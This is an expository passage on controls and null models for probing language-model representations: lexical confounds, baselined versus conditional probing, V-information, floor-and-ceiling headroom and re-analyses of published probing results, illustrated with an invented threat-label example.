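# Null models and controls for separating human annotations from shared words in model representations

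## How shared words can imitate agreement with human labels

Researchers often compare a language model's internal activity with labels that people have given to the same texts. Texts with the same label tend to contain the same words, so activity that reflected only which words are present would also match the labels, sometimes very closely. Researchers usually conclude from a match that the model has learned the distinction behind the labels. Null models and controls are procedures for telling whether it has, or whether the match comes only from shared words.

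### Representations and annotations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector, the input embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. The model then revises the vectors in a series of steps called layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Llama 2 70B has 80. A token's *representation* at a given layer is its vector after that layer. To represent a whole sentence, researchers usually average its tokens' vectors or use the last token's vector.

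In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the representation after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

where h(0) is the input embedding, a(k) is what layer k gathers from the tokens of the text (attention), and m(k) is what the layer then computes at each position separately. The word's own embedding is therefore a term in the sum at every depth, and it stays there unless later terms happen to cancel it. For that reason alone one should expect some trace of word identity in any representation, whatever else the representation holds.

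A *human annotation* is a label, rating or link that people have assigned. Some annotations apply to single words. In SemCor, a corpus of 37,176 sentences, annotators marked the dictionary senses of words in context. Other annotations apply to whole texts, such as the tense of the main verb or whether a message is a threat. Annotators also judge pairs, for example whether one sentence follows from another or how similar two words are in meaning.

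### Probes, features and similarities

The most common way to compare representations with annotations is to train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts the annotation from the representation. The researcher freezes the model, runs annotated texts through it, collects the vectors at one layer, fits the probe on some of them and reports its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the probe, the annotated data, the model and the model's training data, so it doesn't measure the representation alone.

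A second method uses annotations only after training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to approximate each representation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights z at zero. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and its weight on a given token is its activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that uses the annotations to select features. The researcher takes each feature's highest activation in every text, then divides the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups by the pooled standard deviation. The features with the largest differences (the top 100 in the paper's experiments) become candidates for representing the labelled concept, such as reasoning.

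Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, can compare a model with human ratings or human links between items without fitting anything. It uses two tables of distances between every pair of items. One holds the distances according to the model, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the items' vectors, and the other holds the distances according to people. For n items, the researcher lists the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each table and computes a rank correlation between the two lists, as *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) does for five language models and a set of human word ratings. Much of the method's appeal is that the two systems need not have the same number of dimensions, or any dimension in common.

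### Lexical confounds

A *lexical confound* is a property of the words present that correlates with the annotation and could explain the match by itself. The simplest example is word identity. For most words, it is enough to predict the part of speech, though some words need context, such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in other sentences. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared the representations of BERT, an early transformer, with a control that carries only the identity of the word. BERT's representations gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

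Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the pull of word identity directly. They took 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and built sentence pairs of four kinds, crossing same or different word with same or different meaning. "Bank" the lender beside "bank" the riverside shares a word and no meaning; a pair of synonyms shares a meaning and no word. Across nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the neurons' activity overlapped more when the word was the same than when the meaning was. They express the excess as a ratio:

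(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A ratio above zero means that form contributes more than sense. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers, and it never reaches zero in any model Ait Hou and Hwa tested. For the raw token embeddings it lies between 0.71 and 0.88. They conclude that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings, but these figures are also consistent with inheritance, in which the word's vector introduces the overlap and the layers dilute it.

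Sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these ambiguous words responded similarly to both senses. One feature in a GPT-2 dictionary did so for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", although its automatically generated label was about intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Sense is still present, since a probe on the small group of neurons that did separate the senses identified the correct one 91.1% of the time. But word form is the larger signal, so a score that does not distinguish it from sense will mostly reflect word form.

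Shared word stems are a confound that counting whole words misses. "Threat", "threaten" and "threatening" are three entries in a word list, but a model may well build them from common pieces, which a probe can detect. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore describes input texts by short runs of letters as well as by words when estimating what can be predicted from the text alone.

Word frequency can also imitate agreement with human labels, even when no particular word is shared. Barez and colleagues again use part of speech as an example. The most common words in English are mostly articles, prepositions and the like, so a probe that detected only word frequency would score above chance on part of speech. The same problem can arise in studies of word similarity. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares the match between models and human judgments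 with distances computed from word frequency, word length and spelling similarity, any of which might account for part of the match.

For pairs of texts, the shared words that matter most are rare ones. If two reports both mention a centrifuge, an annotator will probably link them, and an SAE feature that responds to "centrifuge" will be active in both and almost nowhere else. The match between the feature and the link looks striking because the feature is so rare, but a single shared word produced it. A simple percentage of shared words would barely reflect this overlap, because common words such as "the" and "of" dominate the count.

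Fixed phrasing can also imitate agreement with human labels. Texts in which a model reasons step by step use phrases such as "Wait" and "let us consider" far more often than direct answers do. Ma and colleagues offer a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to be especially prone to picking up such phrases. In their simplified model, a reasoning text contributes one stable direction for the stock phrase and a second component that varies over k − 1 other directions, because people and models can reason in many different words. A sparsity penalty of size λ applies to every direction in use. The stock phrase needs only one direction, so its penalty is small, but the expected share of the varied component that survives shrinks exponentially as (k − 1)λ² grows. The calculation is idealised and covers only one step of the method, but it is consistent with their finding that many candidate "reasoning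 features" respond to a few tokens inserted into ordinary text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a similar case from a related kind of dictionary, where a feature for glowing superlatives also activates on the same words inside factual proper names.

Shared words also affect pairwise similarities, since two texts with many tokens in common start from nearly the same set of embeddings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested triplets made of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Later layers pass more often than middle ones, but failures occur at all depths. Even models trained specifically to place similar meanings together struggle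 when the distractor changes only a colour or who did what to whom, although they are almost perfect when it swaps one named entity for another.

### What a high score may support

A high score can lead a researcher to three different claims. The weakest is that the annotation can be read from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues show why this claim adds little. The model computes the representation from the sentence, so the representation cannot hold more information about the annotation than the sentence does. If the model gives every token in every context its own distinct vector, the vectors of the whole sentence hold exactly as much. Since people assigned the labels by reading the text, a sufficiently powerful probe could almost certainly recover them from the vectors. A simple probe adds evidence that the labels are easy to recover.

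People are usually interested in the stronger claim that one can read the annotation from the representation beyond what the words alone reveal. A score can't support this claim without a second score for comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe has done this.

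The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information to produce its output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still predicted tense from one such model's representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, starting the same design from random embeddings lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

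Larger models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features in Gemma 2 9B by their alignment with a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one.

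A model can use a representation that captures nothing beyond the words in its input. For example, a model that refuses every request containing "bomb" is using only that word. The controls described here help test whether a representation captures more than the words. To establish that the model uses the representation, a researcher has to intervene in the model.

### An invented example

Later sections return to the following example, which is invented. A researcher has 1,000 test sentences, and annotators have labelled 500 of them "threat". Some sentences contain a weapon word such as "knife" or "gun":

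| | Weapon word | No weapon word |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 400 | 100 |
| Not a threat | 100 | 400 |

The rule "weapon word means threat" is right on 800 of 1,000 sentences, a score of 0.80. It misses 100 threats such as "I know where your daughter goes to school" and wrongly flags 100 harmless sentences such as "The museum keeps the duke's pistol in a glass case". A probe trained on a model's representations scores 0.86. It is right on 770 of the 800 sentences the rule gets right and on 90 of the 200 the rule gets wrong.

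A score of 0.86 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only six points above the rule's score. A quite different probe could also score 0.86 by correctly judging 700 of the 800 sentences where the weapon word matches the label and 160 of the 200 where it misleads. The researcher's actual probe gets fewer than half of those 200 right, so the researcher cannot tell from the overall score which kind of probe they have.

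Several controls use a *null model*, a version of the data or of the language model built so that the effect under test is absent. Any score it still reaches must have another source. The most direct control needs no null model. A researcher trains a simple predictor on the words alone and credits the representation only with what it adds. Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis many times shows what scores chance produces, and giving each word a random fixed label shows what a probe can achieve by memorising. An untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much a probe can extract before any training. Matching on rarity compares the words or features under study with others that are equally rare, so that rarity cannot explain the difference. A researcher can also change the words while keeping the annotation the same, and check whether the representation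 changes with the words or stays the same like the annotation.

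## Subtracting what the words alone predict

Subtracting the score of a words-alone predictor in the obvious way can give a negative result even for a representation that clearly adds information beyond the words.

### What counts as the words alone

The simplest lexical baseline is a table of word counts, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection. A classifier trained on these counts has no knowledge of the language beyond what it learns from the annotated texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses one to check probes for Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that sorts exam questions into six levels, from recalling facts to creating something new. Questions at each level tend to open with characteristic verbs, such as "define" for recall and "design" for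 creation. The word-count classifier reached 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The study concludes that its probes found information beyond the words themselves, though even a perfect probe could have scored only 27 points higher than the word-count classifier.

A second baseline in the same study, built on sentence embeddings (one vector per question), reached only 62%. The more sophisticated baseline was weaker, so it is worth trying several and subtracting the strongest.

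Many studies use non-contextual word embeddings instead, either the model's own input embeddings or a separate set such as fastText. These vectors encode information about word meaning learned from large amounts of text. "Knife" and "dagger" have similar vectors, so a probe trained on threats that include "knife" but not "dagger" may still label "dagger" as a threat. Subtracting an embedding baseline therefore removes not only the effect of word identity but also much of what the model has learned about the meanings of single words. This makes it a suitable control for claims about context, but too strict for a claim that the model has learned anything at all.

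The choice of words-alone baseline can reverse a result. In the Turkish part-of-speech data of Pimentel and colleagues, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.03 bits before one sees anything (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). A probe on BERT's representations reduces this to 0.36 bits, a probe on fastText vectors to 0.23, and a probe that receives only an arbitrary code for each word to 0.88. BERT is thus 0.13 bits worse than the fastText baseline and 0.52 bits better than the arbitrary-code baseline. FastText probably does better than the arbitrary code because it builds its vectors partly from runs of letters, which helps with a language that marks grammar in word endings, while an arbitrary code is no help with a word missing from the training data.

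### Baselined probing

Write φ(X) for the representation of a text X, B for the baseline, and Perf for the score that a probe reaches on held-out data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the name baselined probing to the usual subtraction:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

For the invented threat data this is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

Subtracting one probe's accuracy from the other's can mislead, because the two probes may succeed on different items. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that holds only the facts about part of speech that word identity leaves open. It might encode that "love", usually a verb, is a noun in a particular sentence, but hold nothing about words that have their usual tag. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 words have their usual tag and 50 do not. A probe on word identity is right on the 950. A probe on the representation is right on the 50,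 and on the others it can only predict the most common tag, which might be correct for 190 of them. Its accuracy is 0.24, so baselined probing gives 0.24 − 0.95 = −0.71, even though the representation holds exactly the information that word identity lacks.

The Turkish result is a mild case of the same thing, although no real language model is so lopsided. In theory, BERT's vector for a word in context contains at least as much information about the tag as the word itself does, because the word can be identified from the vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative differences to the difficulty of learning to identify the word from limited data. A negative difference therefore does not show that BERT would add nothing to fastText.

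### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline and the representation joined end to end, and the other receives the baseline followed by zeros:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, so any other constant would work. Both probes have the words, so the difference between their scores doesn't depend on whether the representation also encodes them. In the part-of-speech example, the joint probe can take the usual tag from B and the exceptions from φ(X). It tags all 1,000 words correctly, so the difference is 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05.

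In the threat data, this repair changes how two representations compare. The researcher's probe and the alternative probe both score 0.86 overall, so baselined probing gives 0.06 for both. But of the 200 sentences that break the weapon-word rule, the researcher's probe gets 90 right and the alternative gets 160. If we assume, optimistically, that adding the rule to each probe produces a joint probe that is right wherever either the rule or the original probe was right, the researcher's representation reaches 890 correct sentences, a gain of 0.09 over the rule, and the other reaches 960, a gain of 0.16. Only the conditional comparison shows that the second representation contains much more information about the sentences that the words get wrong.

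### Usable information

A difference between two scores is easier to interpret if it estimates a quantity with known properties. One such quantity, Shannon's mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is unsuitable here because, under the data-processing inequality, a representation of a sentence can never have more mutual information with an annotation than the sentence itself has. A system that gave every possible sentence its own number would have as much mutual information with any annotation as BERT has.

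Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, decryption makes the information usable. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input r and assigns a probability to every possible label. The V-entropy is the average penalty of the best predictor in the set:

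H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](y)

The penalty is zero when f gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. (The exact definition uses an infimum, for sets with no single best member.) The *V-information* from R to Y is the reduction in this penalty when the predictor may use R:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to several inputs, which gives a conditional form:

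I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

Conditional probing estimates this quantity when the score is the negative of cross-entropy, the average penalty on held-out data. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Baselined and conditional probing then agree in theory, provided that the representation determines the baseline. Their results differ in practice because real probes can represent only some functions.

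Half of the sentences in the threat data are threats, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A predictor that knows only whether a weapon word is present should assign a probability of 0.8 to the likelier label. Its average penalty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so the weapon words remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty. The same predictor has an accuracy of 0.80, which is 0.30 above guessing out of a possible 0.50. The words therefore account for 60% of the possible gain in accuracy but only 28% of the uncertainty in bits, so anyone claiming that words explain "most" of a result needs to name the measure.

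Like mutual information, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the input is independent of the label. Both properties require the set V to include predictors that ignore the extra input, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. Linear probes meet this condition because they can set the weights on that input to zero. Estimates from limited data can still be slightly negative, because a probe with more inputs has more ways to overfit.

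Pimentel and colleagues had instead argued from the data-processing inequality that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and that they would learn about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representation. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong target, and that choosing V states a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the label. The two positions overlap, because Pimentel and colleagues also called for a formal account of how easy information is to extract, and they mention V-information in a footnote as a possible attempt.

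V-information has a drawback here because computation on a single word can create usable information. Suppose a linear probe cannot separate nouns from verbs in the input embeddings, but an early layer transforms each word's vector, without using neighbouring words, so that a linear probe can. Conditional probing will then show a gain even though the layer has added no context. To rule this out, a researcher can give the baseline a more powerful probe or replace the embeddings with a code that explicitly identifies each word.

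### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tried both subtractions on two models, using linear probes and the model's own input embeddings as the baseline. ELMo, an early contextual model, has two layers above its embeddings. The figures are in bits:

| Annotation | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
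| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Earlier work had found more grammatical information in the first layer than in the second, and the baselined figures agree. For part of speech, conditioning on the embeddings halves the difference between the layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. The difference shrinks because the word embedding could still add 0.04 bits to layer 2 but only 0.02 to layer 1. This added information is the conditional figure minus the baselined figure, which equals H_V(Y | φ(X)) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)). The second layer has kept nearly all the information that came from context, but a linear probe has more trouble recovering from it what the word itself would reveal.

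The same algebra shows that the conditional figure can be lower than the baselined one only through estimation error. It is 0.01 lower for sentiment in layer 1. Since errors can be that large, the differences in the named-entity row, which are all 0.01 or 0.02, shouldn't be given much weight.

RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, shows a similar pattern over a greater depth. Under baselined probing, part-of-speech information appears to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that this decay affects information the embeddings already supplied, while the information they don't supply persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning also reduces the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it changes nothing for named entities and sentiment. So the flaw in baselined probing matters most for annotations that word identity nearly determines, which are also the ones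 where a lexical confound is most likely.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.06 over the words is modest if the words leave 0.20 to explain, and large if they leave 0.07. Garg therefore measures a probe against two reference points. The definitions use R², the share of the variance in a numerical target that a predictor explains. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. Let T be the target, O a restricted set of inputs that the researcher declares in advance, such as the words in a text, and I the full input. Then

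floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains in T, on average, once one knows O. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from I. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. The share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

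A poor probe can score below the floor. A score at or below the floor gives no evidence of anything beyond O.

For categorical labels, accuracy can replace R². In the threat example, the floor is 0.80. If the full text determines every label, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.20, so U = 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. This means the probe achieves 30% of the possible improvement over the weapon words alone.

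The floor and ceiling are both estimates in practice, and errors in them change U. If annotators disagree about some sentences and no reader could match more than 95% of the labels, the headroom is 0.15 and U rises to 0.40, so setting the ceiling at 1 is the cautious choice. A floor that is too low inflates U. If the researcher had looked only for "knife" and scored 0.70, U would have been 0.16/0.30, or 0.53, with the same probe and data. Garg estimates the floor with several kinds of predictor and keeps whichever does best on a separate part of the data. When no single floor is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich ones.

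Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose that the target depends on O and on a hidden quantity Z, which the rest of the input, X, helps to reveal. In the threat example Z might be the writer's intention. Garg calls one case *weak target sensitivity*: the target hardly depends on Z. If annotators marked almost every sentence with a weapon word as a threat, whatever the writer meant, the words would predict the label nearly perfectly and the floor would rise to meet the ceiling. The other case is *weak identification*, in which the input hardly reveals Z. Messages such as "See you tomorrow" may or may not be threats, and if most were like that the ceiling would fall towards the floor. Each case has its own bound:

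headroom ≤ E[L(O)² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

Here L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target can change with Z for a given O, M is the most that Z can change the target, and MI is the mutual information between X and Z given O. The first bound is small when L(O) is small, and the second is small when MI is. With little headroom, even an ideal representation could not score much higher than the words alone, so a small gain is not evidence that the model has failed to learn the distinction.

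### A test with known reference points

Garg tested the method on a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. Small transformers, with 3,300 to 794,000 parameters, learned to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies of the same effect. For each study i, the model receives an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². It does not receive τ², the variance of the true effects across studies. Pooling the studies correctly requires weighting each by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

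The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The restricted input O was the list of sampling variances, which is analogous to the words in a text. It is openly available and partly predicts the target, but it contains no information about the hidden quantity. The full input also included the estimates.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance, and no longer τ², made up most of the total. For the largest model the results were:

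| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor (exact) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling (exact) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered, U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data, but the best possible score fell just as sharply. The representation captured about the same share of what was available, so the fall does not show that it broke down, even though the model's prediction error rose twelvefold. The change made the target less dependent on τ² and made τ² harder to infer. Weak identification was the main cause, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08. When the probe predicted τ² itself, the floor was zero throughout and U stayed almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.85.

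U can stay steady even when the model does worse relative to an ideal estimator that is told τ². The model's error was within 3% of that estimator's on the original data, but about twice as large on the changed data. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ², but we can't tell how much from the probe results, which measure only what can be read from the representation.

Conditional probing without a ceiling would have led to the wrong conclusion. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the representation to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom, also estimated with a linear predictor, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the ratio stayed at 0.95. Conditional probing and the ceiling are compatible because, for numerical targets, conditional probing measures a difference in R². If a probe's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, its logarithmic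 penalty equals its squared error plus a constant. Dividing the conditional V-information by the variance of T therefore gives R² for the two inputs together minus R² for the baseline alone.

The recovered share also depends on how the ceiling is estimated. On the original data, the linear estimate of the ceiling is 0.63, below the exact value of 0.82, and using it instead of the exact value raises the recovered share from 0.78 to 0.95. Most human annotations have no exact ceiling, so comparing U between two datasets is safer than relying on its value for one.

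The basic form of U also has the weakness of baselined probing, because the probe in the numerator uses only the representation, without O. Garg gives a conditional version, which instead uses the R² of a probe trained on O and the representation together. With ideal predictors, the conditional version is never lower than the basic one, and the gap between them is the information in O that the representation has lost, as a share of the headroom. In the meta-analysis, the two differed by at most 0.02. The conditional version is the better choice when a researcher suspects that a late layer may have discarded word identity.

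Either version is unstable when headroom is small. If the floor is 0.97, a one-point difference between probe and floor changes U by a third. It is better to compare the raw scores in such cases, as Garg does for several of the published language-model probes re-analysed in the same paper.

### Holding word overlap constant in pairwise comparisons

Representational similarity analysis uses no probe, but it needs the same correction for what the words alone predict. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared sentences with versions that replaced only one compound noun. The more words two sentences shared, the more similar their vectors were, with moderate to strong correlations in both English and Portuguese. The natural English sentences averaged 23 words, so they shared over 91% of their words with their partners, compared with over 60% for five-word test sentences.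 The natural pairs also had more similar vectors, and the paper notes that the greater overlap could explain this.

The usual correction is a *partial correlation*. The researcher makes a third table of distances between the items, based on word overlap or some other lexical property, and lists its entries in the same order as those from the model and from people. Call the three lists m (model), h (human) and w (words). The correlation between m and h with w held constant is

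r(m, h | w) = [r(m, h) − r(m, w) · r(h, w)] / √[(1 − r(m, w)²)(1 − r(h, w)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation expected between the model and human judgments if the words were all they had in common. Suppose the model correlates at 0.40 with human judgments and at 0.60 with word overlap, and the judgments correlate at 0.50 with word overlap. The expected correlation is 0.30, and the partial correlation is 0.10/0.69, or 0.14. If the model's correlation with human judgments had been 0.30, the partial correlation would have been zero. A lexical property can account for a match only if it correlates with both the model and the judgments. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) applies partial correlation to a related question, separating the contributions of different models to a match with brain activity.

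Regression gives the same result. The researcher predicts m and h separately from w, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, use a close variant to compare image-recognition networks, with the similarity of the raw images in place of word overlap. They tested one pair of networks scrambled with random noise and another pair related by training. Before the correction, the first-layer similarity was 0.99 for the scrambled pair and 0.95 for the related pair. The scrambled pair scored high because both networks preserved which images looked alike to begin with. After the correction, the similarity was 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

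The correction assumes a linear relationship. Cui and colleagues checked this for one of their networks by adding squared and higher terms, which made little difference. The assumption is less safe for texts, where one shared rare word may matter more than several common ones. An overlap table that weights words by rarity, as TF-IDF does, should remove more of the confound than a plain percentage, but if the table measures the confound imperfectly, some of it will remain. Table entries are also not independent, because each item appears in many pairs, so the significance tests in standard correlation software can overstate significance. Cui and colleagues tested for this dependence in their regression errors and did not find it, but other data may have it.

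Regression can also show how much one table adds to several others at once, which makes it the pairwise counterpart of conditional probing. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models' answers in word-association tasks predict the similarities between the same models' internal vectors for 5,000 nouns. The answers come from the models, so this does not test human annotations, but the procedure would also work for them. In one task, the model saw a cue and a list of 16 words and picked the two most related to the cue. Similarities based on these answers had a correlation of 0.43 with the internal ones. FastText, BERT and an average of the other language models together predicted the internal similarities for held-out words with an R² of 0.569, and adding the association answers raised it by 0.022. Free association, in which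 the model names any five words, had a raw correlation of 0.18 and added 0.002 to the R².

That drop is much larger than word identity could explain. The baseline included the internal similarities of seven other language models, which presumably capture a good deal of meaning, so the gain of 0.022 measures what is specific to one model. A baseline of fastText alone would have tested the narrower question of whether the match goes beyond the words.

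### Concreteness in human and model similarity

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* applies these methods to human judgments of single words. Forty German speakers saw sets of three nouns and picked the one that fitted least well with the others. The 40 nouns form 9,880 possible sets, and each participant judged 247 of them. Each pair of nouns appeared together in 38 sets, and the pair's similarity was the proportion of those sets in which the participant picked the third noun. These similarities correlated with those from the models' non-contextual embeddings at 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of BERT, and 0.14 for GPT-2.

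Besides frequency, length and spelling similarity, the study considered concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive ("table" rather than "justice"). The human similarities correlated with concreteness at 0.53 when the other three were held constant, but did not correlate with any of those three when concreteness was held constant. Frequency therefore cannot explain the match for these nouns, even though BERT's embeddings do reflect it. Concreteness also correlated with the embeddings, at 0.30 for fastText and 0.06 for GPT-2.

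To measure how much concreteness affects the agreement between people and models, the study trained a regression to predict each embedding from the word's concreteness rating, subtracted the prediction and recomputed the similarities. The correlation with people fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing any of the other three properties lowered it by less than 7.6%. About four fifths of the correlation remained after removing concreteness, so the figures support a more limited claim than the study's conclusion that concreteness substantially drives the agreement. For word2vec, a 26% drop from 0.53 leaves about 0.39. Applying the partial-correlation formula to the fastText figures gives a similar result, a fall from 0.51 to roughly 0.43.

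The choice of nouns also favoured this result. They came from a single cluster of related words, and the researchers picked many of them for being especially concrete or abstract, while keeping most within a narrow range of length. Concreteness therefore had much more room to affect the match than length did. Ratings of how easily a word brings an image to mind correlated with concreteness at 0.93 across the 40 nouns, yet removing these ratings lowered the match by less than removing concreteness did. Because the two ratings are nearly interchangeable, some of this difference probably comes from how well the regression could fit each one, which would make the 20.6% figure less exact than it looks.

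Concreteness also differs from the usual confounds, because whether a word names a thing or an idea is part of its meaning, while frequency and spelling can imitate agreement about meaning. Holding concreteness constant shows what the agreement consists of, and the 20.6% is not spurious in the way that agreement due to shared spelling would be.

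## Published claims re-tested against the text itself

Anyone with the original texts, labels and training-test split can estimate a floor without the language model, by training a classifier on the texts and comparing its performance with the published probe's. Garg did this for four well-known claims: that language models represent the location of places, the state of a board game, the truth of statements and the attributes of their users.

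Garg's text classifiers see only words and fragments of words or, for the board game, a simple summary of the moves. The floor measures what a classifier can learn from the text with only the probe's training examples. It cannot measure how much information the text contains, because in principle the letters of a place name hold everything the model receives. A probe can beat the floor if the model adds knowledge from its training or computes something from the input, but also if the classifier failed to pick up a pattern in the text. Garg sets the ceiling at 1, so the recovered shares of the headroom are approximate.

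### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the representation of each name's last token. They trained similar probes for places in the United States and in New York City, and for the dates of people, artworks and headlines. They concluded from the high scores that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

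Names give away a good deal about location. Spelling varies with language, and some of the American entries name the state outright, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg's text classifier counts every run of two to four characters in the name. The scores are R²:

| Target | Text only | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom recovered (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
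| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures (death) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books (release) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| News headlines (publication) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

For the world and the United States, spelling alone could produce half to two thirds of the raw score, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom. The claim therefore holds at that scale, but not for New York City. There, the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's score lies inside it while the smaller model's lies below. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did relatively best on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of cities. However, many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a larger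 model may simply make better use of them.

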